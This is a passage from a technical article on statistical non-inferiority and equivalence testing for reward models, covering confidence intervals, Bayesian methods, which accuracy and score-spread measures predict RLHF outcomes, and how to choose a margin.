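Tango proposed a better interval in 1998. The simple interval uses one standard error, calculated from the observed counts. Tango's method tries out each possible value θ of the true loss and calculates the standard error that would apply if θ were correct. In the notation of *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the statistic is

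T(θ) = (b − c − nθ) / √(n(2p + θ(1 − θ)))

Here p is the best estimate of the share of pairs that only the candidate gets right, given a true loss of θ. The 90% interval contains every θ for which T(θ) is between −1.645 and 1.645. For the 100 pairs without a disagreement, the interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.6 points, so the claim would fail with a margin of 2 points.

The correction matters less as the number of discordant pairs grows. Tango's method raises the largest plausible loss from 2.43 points to 2.55 in the 400-pair example, but changes it by less than 0.02 points in the 2,000-pair example. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* uses Tango's interval alongside a non-inferiority test by Nam that uses the same formula, so the two always agree.

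These methods assume that the pairs are independent. This may not hold if a benchmark builds several pairs from each prompt, because a model that misunderstands the prompt may get all of them wrong. Hong and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this problem, with 100 to 300 strongly correlated items in each group. In many settings, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only 20–40% of the time. Intervals based on the variation between groups contained it close to 95% of the time. In a non-inferiority test, an interval that is too narrow can lead a developer to pass a degraded model, so a developer with several pairs per prompt should treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

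### Testing a loss of preference confidence

For preference confidence, each pair gives a drop in confidence instead of a right or wrong verdict. If D̄ is the average drop, s the standard deviation of the drops and N the number of pairs, the claim that the true mean drop is less than m passes at the 5% level when

D̄ + 1.645 × s/√N < m

In another invented example, confidence on 800 pairs falls by 0.012 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.0035, and the upper bound on the mean drop is 0.018. This is below the margin of 0.02, so the claim passes, even though a detection test would find the drop significant (p < 0.001).

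The margin here is in units of confidence. Campbell and Gustafson warn against defining it as a multiple of the sample's standard deviation, because the hypothesis would then depend on the data meant to test it. If the drops are skewed, the developer can replace the formula with a bootstrap, which Krishnamachari recommends as the default in computing research. A program draws N drops at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, and averages them. It repeats this about 10,000 times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of the averages fall below.

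The sign-flipping permutation test in Reward Auditor can't show non-inferiority as it stands, because its null hypothesis is that there is no drop, rather than that the drop is m or more.

The sign-flip test can be adapted to a null hypothesis of a mean drop of m by subtracting m from every drop before flipping the signs. This version is exact only if the drops are distributed symmetrically around m, which a true mean drop of m does not guarantee. The original test avoids this problem because an alteration with no effect guarantees that the drops are symmetric around zero.

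The error can be large. Suppose an alteration cuts confidence by 0.8 on 2.5% of pairs and leaves the others unchanged. The true mean drop is 0.02, which equals the margin, so a test should pass the claim no more than 5% of the time. With 100 pairs, the repaired test passes it whenever the sample contains at most one damaged pair, which happens 28% of the time. The formula with D̄ and s passes it 8% of the time, when the sample contains no damaged pairs. Both error rates approach 5% with much larger samples. Krishnamachari notes that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common substitute for the t-test, also assumes roughly symmetrical differences.

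### The Suitability Filter: non-inferiority without labels

All the tests so far need labels, which are hardest to get for a new distribution, such as the answers a policy writes late in RLHF. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini et al., ICML 2025) introduces a non-inferiority test for classifiers that works without labels on the new data.

The developer needs two labelled datasets from the original distribution. The developer trains a logistic regression on one of them to predict whether the classifier will be right on each item, using 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two options. The regression then estimates the probability of a correct answer for each item in the other labelled dataset and in the user's unlabelled data. A one-sided t-test compares the average estimates for these two datasets, with the null hypothesis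 that the average on the user's data is lower by more than m.

If the test rejects this hypothesis, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", because either the classifier is worse or the user supplied too few items. It never returns "unsuitable". Reward Auditor also uses the word "suitable", but with the opposite burden of proof.

The test compares predicted accuracies, so its guarantee depends on how well the predictions are calibrated, meaning how closely their average matches the true accuracy. If δ is the average prediction minus the true accuracy, Pouget and colleagues show that the developer must replace m with a corrected margin:

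m′ = m + δ(original data) − δ(user's data)

Suppose the margin is 3 points and the predictions are correct on the original data but 5 points too high on the user's data. The corrected margin is −2 points, so predicted accuracy would have to be at least 2 points higher on the user's data than on the original data to support the claim. Calculating δ for the user's data requires some labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time, and say they can't guarantee any limit on wrong passes without adequate calibration.

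The main experiments used no correction and a margin of zero, so the filter had to show that accuracy was no lower at all. They included nearly 29,000 comparisons on a benchmark of satellite images from different years and regions. Accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points in about 8,400 of these, and the filter never gave the verdict "suitable" for any of them. It occasionally gave that verdict wrongly when the fall was smaller. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher on the user's data, it answered "suitable" at least 80% of the time.

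These results suggest that the predictions were calibrated well enough for those images, but they are weaker evidence for reward models under RLHF. A reward model's preference confidence would be a natural signal for the filter, but training pushes the policy towards answers that score highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. Confidence could then stay high while accuracy falls. Pouget and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to defeat the filter, and this training pressure may break that assumption without anyone intending it. A developer could still use the filter to decide where to spend a labelling budget, but a certificate would require at least a sample of fresh labels.

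### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and use the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior gives the probability that the loss is below the margin, which a p-value does not. If the prior treats all differences as equally plausible, the probability of a loss below 2 points in the 2,000-pair example is about 99.6%, and the probability of a loss below 1 point is about 78%. With 400 pairs, the probability of a loss below 2 points is about 90%.

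One decision rule uses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), which is the range between the margins. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes John Kruschke's version of the rule. The analyst finds the 95% highest density interval (HDI), which contains the 95% most credible values of the difference. The analyst accepts equivalence if the HDI lies entirely inside the ROPE, rejects it if the HDI lies entirely outside, and otherwise remains undecided. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the HDI almost coincides with a 95% confidence interval, so the rule is slightly stricter than TOST at the 5% level.

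The other common tool is the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. As *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* explains, multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. To test equivalence, the analyst can compare the hypothesis that the difference lies inside the margins with the hypothesis that it lies outside them. Researchers often treat a factor above 3 or 10 as sufficient evidence.

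A Bayes factor depends heavily on how large a difference the analyst expected. In the 2,000-pair example with a 1-point margin, where TOST was inconclusive, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point gives a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of equivalence. A standard deviation of 5 points gives about 19, enough to pass even the stricter threshold. The second Bayes factor is larger because the wider prior gave equivalence only a 16% chance, which the data raised to 78%. That still leaves a 22% chance that the difference is at least 1 point, and nearly all of that is a chance of loss.

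Statisticians disagree about whether Bayes factors offer an advantage. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023, online 2021), Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the HDI rule and the Bayes factor in simulations and recommended the Bayes factor, especially for small samples. They found that TOST and the HDI rule generally needed more than 250 cases per group to be useful, even with fairly wide margins.

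Campbell and Gustafson suspected that the Bayes factor passed more true claims because it also passed more false ones. They repeated the simulations, with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 scenarios, and adjusted the Bayesian thresholds so that all the methods had the same maximum rate of wrong passes. The differences in power almost vanished, though TOST was still somewhat weaker in small samples. Limiting wrong passes to 5% required Bayes factor thresholds between 4 and 196, depending on the scenario. The original study had found wrong-pass rates above 60% with the usual thresholds of 3 and 10 and a narrow margin.

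Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, replied that such calibration has little bearing on how researchers use these methods. They accept that their version of the Bayes factor had both higher power and a higher error rate at typical thresholds. Their point about practice is fair, but the higher error rate makes those thresholds a poor choice for claiming that a reward model is sound, because the test is meant to prevent a degraded model from passing.

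In *Allowing for Indecisive Outcomes*, Göppert, Meyen and Franz reran the simulations with "undecided" as a separate verdict. They also found that the Bayes factor was more often undecided when the conditions truly differed than when they were equivalent, which biases its verdicts towards equivalence. Changing the thresholds symmetrically did not remove the bias. Their later conference talk, *Comparing Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Tests Using Regions of Decision*, suggests that the HDI rule or its equivalent with confidence intervals may be preferable.

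A Bayesian analysis of a reward model can still be useful because it directly gives the probability that the loss is tolerable, and an informative prior can include evidence from earlier compressions of similar models. But if a claim passes with 400 pairs only because of that prior, it relies on evidence from the earlier models, and the developer has to defend the assumption that the new model resembles them.

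## Which property of a reward model should the test measure?

Passing a non-inferiority test supports a claim only about the quantity tested. If a developer tests pairwise accuracy, the result doesn't show whether the sizes of the scores, which RLHF also uses, have degraded. The developer therefore needs to choose the measure before choosing the margin. The table lists the main candidates.

| Measure | Losses it can miss | What it costs |
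|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Changes in score gaps that keep the order; errors on responses unlike the test pairs | Labelled pairs and a few minutes of computing |
| Preference confidence | Worse rankings hidden by larger gaps | Nothing beyond the cost of accuracy |
| Spread of scores across responses to a prompt | Wrong rankings, even a complete reversal | Fresh responses from the policy, but no labels |
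| Best-of-n results | Any change that leaves the top choice alone | n responses per prompt and a way to grade the chosen ones |
| Quality of a trained policy | Losses that one training set-up happens to tolerate | Hundreds of GPU hours per training run |

Malik and colleagues scored a typical reward model of 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 in about 8 minutes, while each of their RLHF runs took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU hours. If the scoring used one GPU, a training run takes about 5,800 times as many GPU hours. Training three policies with the reference and three with the candidate would take 4,608 GPU hours, so most developers will want a measure that needs less compute and predicts the result.

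### Multiplying and shifting the scores

Suppose a reward model scores three responses to one prompt. The table shows the effect of multiplying all three scores by a constant, or adding a constant to them.

| | A | B | C | Confidence that A beats B | Standard deviation | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | A |
| Times 3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 1.87 | A |
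| Times 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 | A |
| Plus 5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | A |

Multiplying a reward model's scores by a positive constant doesn't change their order, so pairwise accuracy stays the same and best-of-n sampling returns the same response. Confidence, however, ranges from 0.55 to 0.95.

Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between them, so accuracy and confidence stay the same, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. For example, a candidate could score every answer to a mathematics prompt 5 points higher than the reference did. Such a shift is harmless in best-of-n sampling and in RLHF methods that subtract the average score for the prompt, but not in a filter with a fixed threshold.

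Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant can matter in RLHF because it changes the balance between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose that responses A and B start out equally likely, A scores 1 point higher than B, and the penalty has a weight of 1. The policy that best balances reward and penalty then chooses A over B with probability 0.73. Tripling the scores raises that probability to 0.95.

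Some algorithms remove the scale of the reward scores. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation, so the factor of two cancels. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out, so scale still matters to developers who use it.

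The division can also make a rounding error of a hundredth of a point push the policy as hard as a real difference in quality. Scores of 3, 4, 2 and 3 become 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0, and so do scores of 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in each update, and this bound doubles when the variance of the rewards halves, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved the quality and variety of the answers in experiments with a Bradley-Terry style reward.

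With GRPO, a uniform change of scale is harmless, but changes among nearly tied responses may not be. RewardBench 2 has a relevant set of 102 prompts, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score on this set depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers, a comparison that multiplying all the scores by a constant does not affect.

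### What average confidence can hide

Preference confidence, the measure in Reward Auditor, can reveal degradation before the reward model changes which response it prefers in any pair, and it uses the same scores as accuracy. However, it depends on the scale of the scores as well as the quality of the ranking.

In an invented example, the reference model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and its scores in each pair differ by 1. Its average confidence in the labelled-better response is 0.64. The candidate ranks only 75% of pairs correctly, but its scores in each pair differ by 3, so its average confidence is 0.73. Accuracy has fallen by 5 percentage points, yet a non-inferiority test on confidence would pass with enough data.

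The developer can avoid this by first calibrating both models, using separate labelled pairs to find one multiplier for each model that makes its confidence match how often it is right. The gaps become 1.39 for the reference and 1.10 for the candidate, and average confidence falls from 0.68 to 0.63. But calibration also removes any real change of scale, so a developer whose training pipeline uses raw scores should test the scale separately.

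Good calibration is not a substitute for accuracy either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares the two on RewardBench 2 and finds that well-calibrated reward models tend to be accurate, but that ranking models by calibration does not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

### An accurate model with too little spread

RLHF makes a response more likely when its score is above the policy's average for that prompt. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy has little reason to change, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this observation into a theorem. Their measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the policy would write to a prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed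 amount grows at least as fast as

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified type of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good response high and everything else much lower, so the few rankings it gets right are the ones that matter.

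To test this, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but little spread. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, three times with each reward model.

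The other five models ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own responses correctly, but their reward variance was 0.31 to 0.63, compared with 0.11 for the sixth. Training with the sixth model raised the true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

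The negative correlation should be interpreted cautiously because it comes from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be both accurate and slow, and they note that the relationship depends on the models chosen. High variance also helps most early in training. When they trained for longer with one of the less accurate models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

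Score variance alone is a poor measure of a reward model's quality. Flipping the sign of every score reverses every ranking but leaves the variance unchanged. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best reward model also differed between policies.

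A developer also can't fix a low variance just by multiplying the scores, because this amplifies the noise too. When Razin and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments, the pattern did not change. A developer who tests the variance for non-inferiority should therefore normalise both versions' scores as the training pipeline does, and use responses from the policy that the reward model will train. None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

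### RewardBench 2 as a predictor

RewardBench 2 provides the broadest evidence on whether accuracy predicts usefulness. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), staying on topic (495) and questions with several right answers (102). About 70% of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt counts for more in a smaller domain. Ten more errors in instruction following lower the overall score by about 1.0 point, compared with 0.3 points for ten more errors in staying on topic.

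For best-of-n sampling, Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. They then used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the answers it chose was 0.87. This is strong evidence, given the number and variety of reward models, but all the answers came from one language model. They chose a fairly weak one because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference.

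A developer can test best-of-n results directly by generating the answers once, letting the reference and the candidate choose from the same sets, and comparing the choices with the paired methods already described. But if nearly all the answers are correct, even a badly damaged candidate will usually choose a correct one and pass.

The link to RLHF was weaker. Malik and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the same Tulu model once with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each run's scores over nine benchmarks. The starting policy scored 54.1. The table gives five of the 17 results.

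| What the reward model was built from | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, heavily trained | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, low-scoring | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, lowest-scoring | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest accuracy was also the best of the 17 at choosing answers, but it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, the chain of models from which a model descends. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu models share an ancestor but were trained differently afterward. All three reward models built on the Instruct version did poorly in PPO, and changing the weight of the penalty did not close the gap. Two reward models that had the right lineage but were trained on prompts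 unlike those in PPO also fell short.

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the lowest-scoring model. Among the nine reward models with matching lineage, matching prompts and reasonable accuracy, RewardBench 2 scores ranged over 19 points, while PPO scores ranged over only 1.2. In this set-up, accuracy could be used to identify a very bad reward model but not to rank the good ones.

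This is also a weakness of using the trained policy as the measure. A developer who replaced a reward model scoring 68.7 with one scoring 49.8 would have seen no drop in performance after PPO, and might have concluded that the two were interchangeable. The same replacement would have lowered performance by 4.4 points in best-of-16 sampling.

These results come from one starting policy and one algorithm. They also compare separately trained reward models, while a developer usually wants to compare two versions of the same one. Compressing a reward model doesn't change its lineage or training prompts, so accuracy is probably a safer guide after compression than after retraining from a different base.

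### Other evidence on accuracy and RLHF

Four other studies also found that accuracy is an incomplete guide. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores generally produced better policies, but not always. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers.

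Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models, with three runs per combination. ArmoRM again stood in for human judgement. They argue that ordinary accuracy treats all wrong rankings alike, although some do no harm. If a bad response scores above a good one but below the policy's average, training will generally still make the bad response rarer. Some errors can even help. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a mediocre but much more common one has 0.8. A policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives that response a low score prevents this.

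They therefore proposed harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response scores below the policy's average. It requires some sampling from the policy, but this takes little compute compared with a training run. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a rough 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.78, so the study is better evidence that accuracy is unreliable than that it is useless.

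*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger predictor of the trained policy's quality. It studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale before choosing between two responses. Such a model can pick the right response for a bad reason, for example because that response contains a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues therefore measured how often the verdict was right and the rationale also matched a reference rationale, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, this measure had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policy's quality, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

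Those figures come from seven reward models and one policy, Qwen3-8B, and one reward model accounts for most of the contrast. RRM-32B had an ordinary accuracy of 74.7%, but 59% of its correct verdicts had rationales that did not match, and the policy trained with it collapsed. For the other six reward models, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.90 for the stricter measure and 0.81 for ordinary accuracy. The study provides good evidence that checking rationales can expose a dangerous reward model that accuracy misses, but it does not establish that accuracy is nearly uninformative for the rest. The stricter measure also cannot be used on a reward model that outputs only a score.

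In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that differ between users. Each of their 2,830 pairs contains two good answers, only one of which meets a particular user's stated needs. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its best domain. They tested whether accuracy on these pairs predicts usefulness, using six reward models and a policy of only 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results, higher than for two earlier personalised test sets.

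Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six models, a rank correlation must reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. They defend the rankings with narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, based on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. Those intervals describe how precisely they measured each of the six models, and more pairs would not show whether the correlation holds for other reward models.

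For best-of-n sampling, accuracy is a well-supported measure, especially if the developer measures it on responses from the model that will write the answers. For RLHF, the evidence favours testing both accuracy on the current policy's responses and the spread of the reward model's scores. It also favours reserving full training runs for changes to the reward model's lineage or training data.

### Requiring the whole distribution to match

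Even if the candidate's individual scores have the same distribution as the reference's, the developer still has to choose a measure, because the two models could rank responses differently. If the candidate swapped the reference's two scores in every pair, the overall distribution would be identical but every ranking would be reversed.

The distribution would have to cover the scores of several responses to the same prompt together, along with labels for which response is better. Even without the labels, sorting each score into one of ten bands gives 10,000 possible combinations for four responses and a million for six.

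Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out how many samples such comparisons need. They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the differences in probability across all n categories. The easier task is to distinguish identical distributions from ones at least ε₂ apart. The harder task, called tolerant testing, is to distinguish distributions no more than ε₁ apart from those at least ε₂ apart. If the reference distribution is known exactly, the number of samples for tolerant testing is roughly

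√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) × max(r, r²), where r = ε₁/ε₂²

Testing for identity means setting ε₁ to zero, which removes the second term. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, the second term dominates when n is large. With a million categories, √n is 1,000, while n/log n is about 72,000. Developers normally have only samples from the reference, in which case the data needed for identity testing grows with n^(2/3), or 10,000 here, but tolerant testing still needs more. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers show how the data requirements grow and are not sample sizes to plan with.

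The harder task needs more samples because it allows small differences. When the alternative is exact identity, a test only has to detect that the differences add up to more than chance would produce. When some difference is acceptable, the test has to estimate the size of the total difference, even though most of the million categories will have few samples or none. Testing for identity instead would not solve the developer's problem, because compression almost always changes some scores slightly, and an identity test has no guaranteed result when distributions are close but not identical.

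Testing takes less effort if the reference and the candidate score the same responses, because the developer can measure how far each score moves instead of comparing two distributions. Suppose the claim is that fewer than 1% of responses change by more than 0.2 points. If the developer draws 299 responses at random and none changes by more than that, the claim passes at the 5% level. When all the scores for a prompt stay within this limit, best-of-n sampling with the candidate cannot choose a response that the reference scored more than 0.4 points below its highest-scoring response. The claim is stricter than many uses require, since adding 5 points to every score would make it fail. A developer who doesn't mind such shifts can use the same method to test how much the score gaps between responses change.

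## How large a loss can be called acceptable?

A confidence interval shows which losses are compatible with the data, but not which of them would matter. Whether a 2-point loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on what the reward model's extra errors lead to. Two more poor choices in every hundred may do almost no harm if the model chooses among draft product descriptions, but they may injure someone if it filters answers about drug doses. Setting the margin therefore requires a judgement about consequences, and the 2-point margin in the earlier examples was only an illustration.

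### Why the margin comes before the data

Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe an extreme case in which a researcher looks at the interval first and then sets the margin just beyond it. In the earlier example with 2,000 pairs, the data allowed a loss of up to 1.47 points, so the margin would be 1.48. Every study passes under this rule, even if the model is badly damaged. A margin that depends only partly on the data does less harm, but in their simulations the rate of wrong passes stayed at 5% only when the margin was independent of the data.

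Developers usually keep a margin independent of the results by fixing it in advance, but they can also use a standard margin for the field. The maker of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, tried and failed to show that it worked better than an older treatment, and had declared no non-inferiority margin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still accepted a claim of non-inferiority. Its reviewer applied the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 points on a measure of average blood sugar, which had not been chosen to fit this trial. The upper end of the interval was 0.3, within that margin. Reward models have no standard margin, so a developer who sets one late cannot defend it in this way.

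Declaring a margin in advance does not make it reasonable, though. The SPORTIF III and V trials compared a new blood thinner, ximelagatran, with warfarin. The researchers had set a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and other blockages, and both trials passed. The FDA's advisers then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

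### Keeping a share of the known effect

The most developed method comes from the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). When an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, it is usually unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the established one. They use earlier placebo trials to estimate the established drug's entire effect, M1. A new drug that is less effective than the established one by M1 or more may be no better than a placebo. The trial's margin is normally M2, the largest loss that doctors would accept, which cannot exceed M1.

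For example, earlier trials had found that streptokinase lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA took 2.1 as M1 and decided that a new clot-dissolving drug, reteplase, had to keep at least half of that benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out a rise in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved the drug.

For a reward model, guessing can play the part of the placebo. The table applies the method to two test formats.

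| | One right answer, one wrong | One right answer, three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Lead over guessing (M1) | 30 points | 51 points |
| Margin if the candidate must keep 90% (M2) | 3.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Margin if the candidate must keep 50% | 15 points | 25.5 points |

Heart trials commonly require a new drug to keep at least half of the existing drug's effect, but the same rule here would let pairwise accuracy fall from 80% to 65%, where chance is 50%. The FDA explains that heart drugs often have small effects, so a stricter margin would make the trials impossibly large. It suggests requiring a larger share of the effect to be kept when the effect is large. That supports requiring a reward model to keep a share such as 90%, although the method gives no reason to choose 90% over 95%.

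M1 should be calculated from the lower confidence bound on the reference's accuracy, because that accuracy is an estimate. If the true lead over guessing is smaller than 30 points, a 3-point loss is more than a tenth of it. If the 80% comes from 2,000 pairs, the 95% interval starts at 78.2%, so M1 is 28.2 points and the margin is 2.8. With 200 pairs, the interval starts at 74.5% and the margin shrinks to 2.4. A reference that got 55% of 200 pairs right would have a lower bound of 48%, which doesn't show any lead over guessing, so no margin could be set this way.

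These estimates have to come from earlier pairs, or the margin will again depend on the data it judges. A developer can avoid this by fixing only the share, which is what the FDA calls the synthesis method. With a_c and a_r for the accuracies of candidate and reference, and g for the accuracy of guessing, the null hypothesis becomes

a_c − g ≤ 0.9 × (a_r − g)

Suppose the reference was right on 1,600 pairs in the 2,000-pair example and the candidate on 1,588. Their leads over guessing are 30 and 29.4 points, and the test easily rejects the null hypothesis. The same data would support the claim that the candidate keeps at least 95% of the lead.

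A margin set as a fixed number of points is risky when conditions change. If the reference has only 60% accuracy on a harder set of pairs, a 3-point loss is 30% of its lead over chance, compared with 10% when its accuracy is 80%. The FDA gives a similar warning with four hypothetical studies in which a drug cuts treatment failures by a quarter. The absolute benefit ranges from 5 to 20 points, depending on the failure rate without the drug. A 20-point margin taken from the study with the most failures would be four times the drug's effect in the study with the fewest. As death rates after heart attacks fell, the agency switched to margins expressed as ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs.

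Defining the margin as a share of above-chance accuracy also has a problem, because keeping 90% is a stricter requirement with three wrong answers than with one. Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above each wrong answer 91.3% of the time, independently, so its accuracy against three wrong answers is 76%. Keeping 90% of the 51 points above chance allows a loss of 5.1 points, which corresponds to a fall of about 2.1 points in pairwise accuracy. Applying the 90% rule directly to pairwise accuracy would allow a fall of 4.1 points.

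Guessing is also a weak comparison, since no developer would replace a reward model with coin flips. Suppose a smaller reward model costs as little to run as the compressed one and has an accuracy of 78%. If compression lowers accuracy from 80% to 77%, the candidate keeps 90% of the reference's lead over guessing but is less accurate than the smaller model. The reference leads the smaller model by 2 points, so requiring the candidate to keep half of that lead gives a margin of 1 point. This seems a better use of the FDA's reasoning, because it compares the candidate with what the developer would otherwise use.

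### Working back from the result that matters

If the developer knows how much loss is tolerable in the final product, the margin follows from a division. Let L be the tolerable loss in the quality of the answers, and k the loss of quality for each point of accuracy lost. Then

m = L / k

k is hard to set because it varies with the models compared. In Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 results, the reward model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 chose answers 4.0 points better than those chosen by the one that scored 68.7, so k is about 0.95. Between the models that scored 68.7 and 49.8, k is 0.23. A developer who could accept a loss of half a point in answer quality would get a margin of 0.5 RewardBench 2 points from the first comparison and 2.1 from the second. The reward model that scored 42.0 chose better answers than the one that scored 49.8, so k is negative for that pair and gives no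 margin.

Those were separately trained models, and versions of one reward model may behave more regularly. A developer could compress the reference by several different amounts, measure accuracy and best-of-n quality each time, and estimate k from the results. Using the upper end of the interval for k is cautious, because a larger k gives a smaller margin. The method is much weaker for RLHF. Replacing the reward model that scored 68.7 with the one that scored 49.8 did not lower the trained policy's score, but it would be unsafe to conclude that a 19-point loss is always acceptable.

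The calculation can also go from a bound on lost accuracy to a bound on lost quality, without a margin. Koobs and Koning (2026) prove in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that an upper bound on an effect gives an upper bound on its consequences, provided the consequences never improve as the effect grows. Multiplying the 1.47-point bound on lost accuracy by a k of 0.95 gives a bound of 1.4 points on lost quality. The confidence level stays at 95%, but only if k is right. The assumption that quality never improves as accuracy falls is plausible for best-of-n sampling. It can fail in RLHF, where Razin and colleagues found that less accurate reward models sometimes trained better policies.

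### Variation when nothing has changed

A margin needs to be larger than the differences that appear when nothing important has changed. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, rerunning the unmodified model moved its score by 0.47 points. A developer who chose a margin of 0.3 points would be treating a 0.3-point difference as material, even though rerunning the same model can produce a larger one.

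For a retrained reward model, the relevant variation is between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other random choices. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, compared their margin with this variation. They trained five variants of a small language model three times each, changing how the model sends each piece of text to specialised parts of the network. Their margin was 0.03 in cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Two runs of one variant differed by 0.013, and the largest difference between variants was 0.023. All ten pairs of variants passed as equivalent. A conventional design with about five times as many routing parameters had a loss 0.033 lower than the best variant, just outside the margin.

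The margin is larger than the noise, since the intervals typically extended about 0.008 either side of the estimate, but the conclusions depend on its exact size. The two most different variants would not have passed as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and the conventional design would probably have passed too with a margin a little above 0.04.

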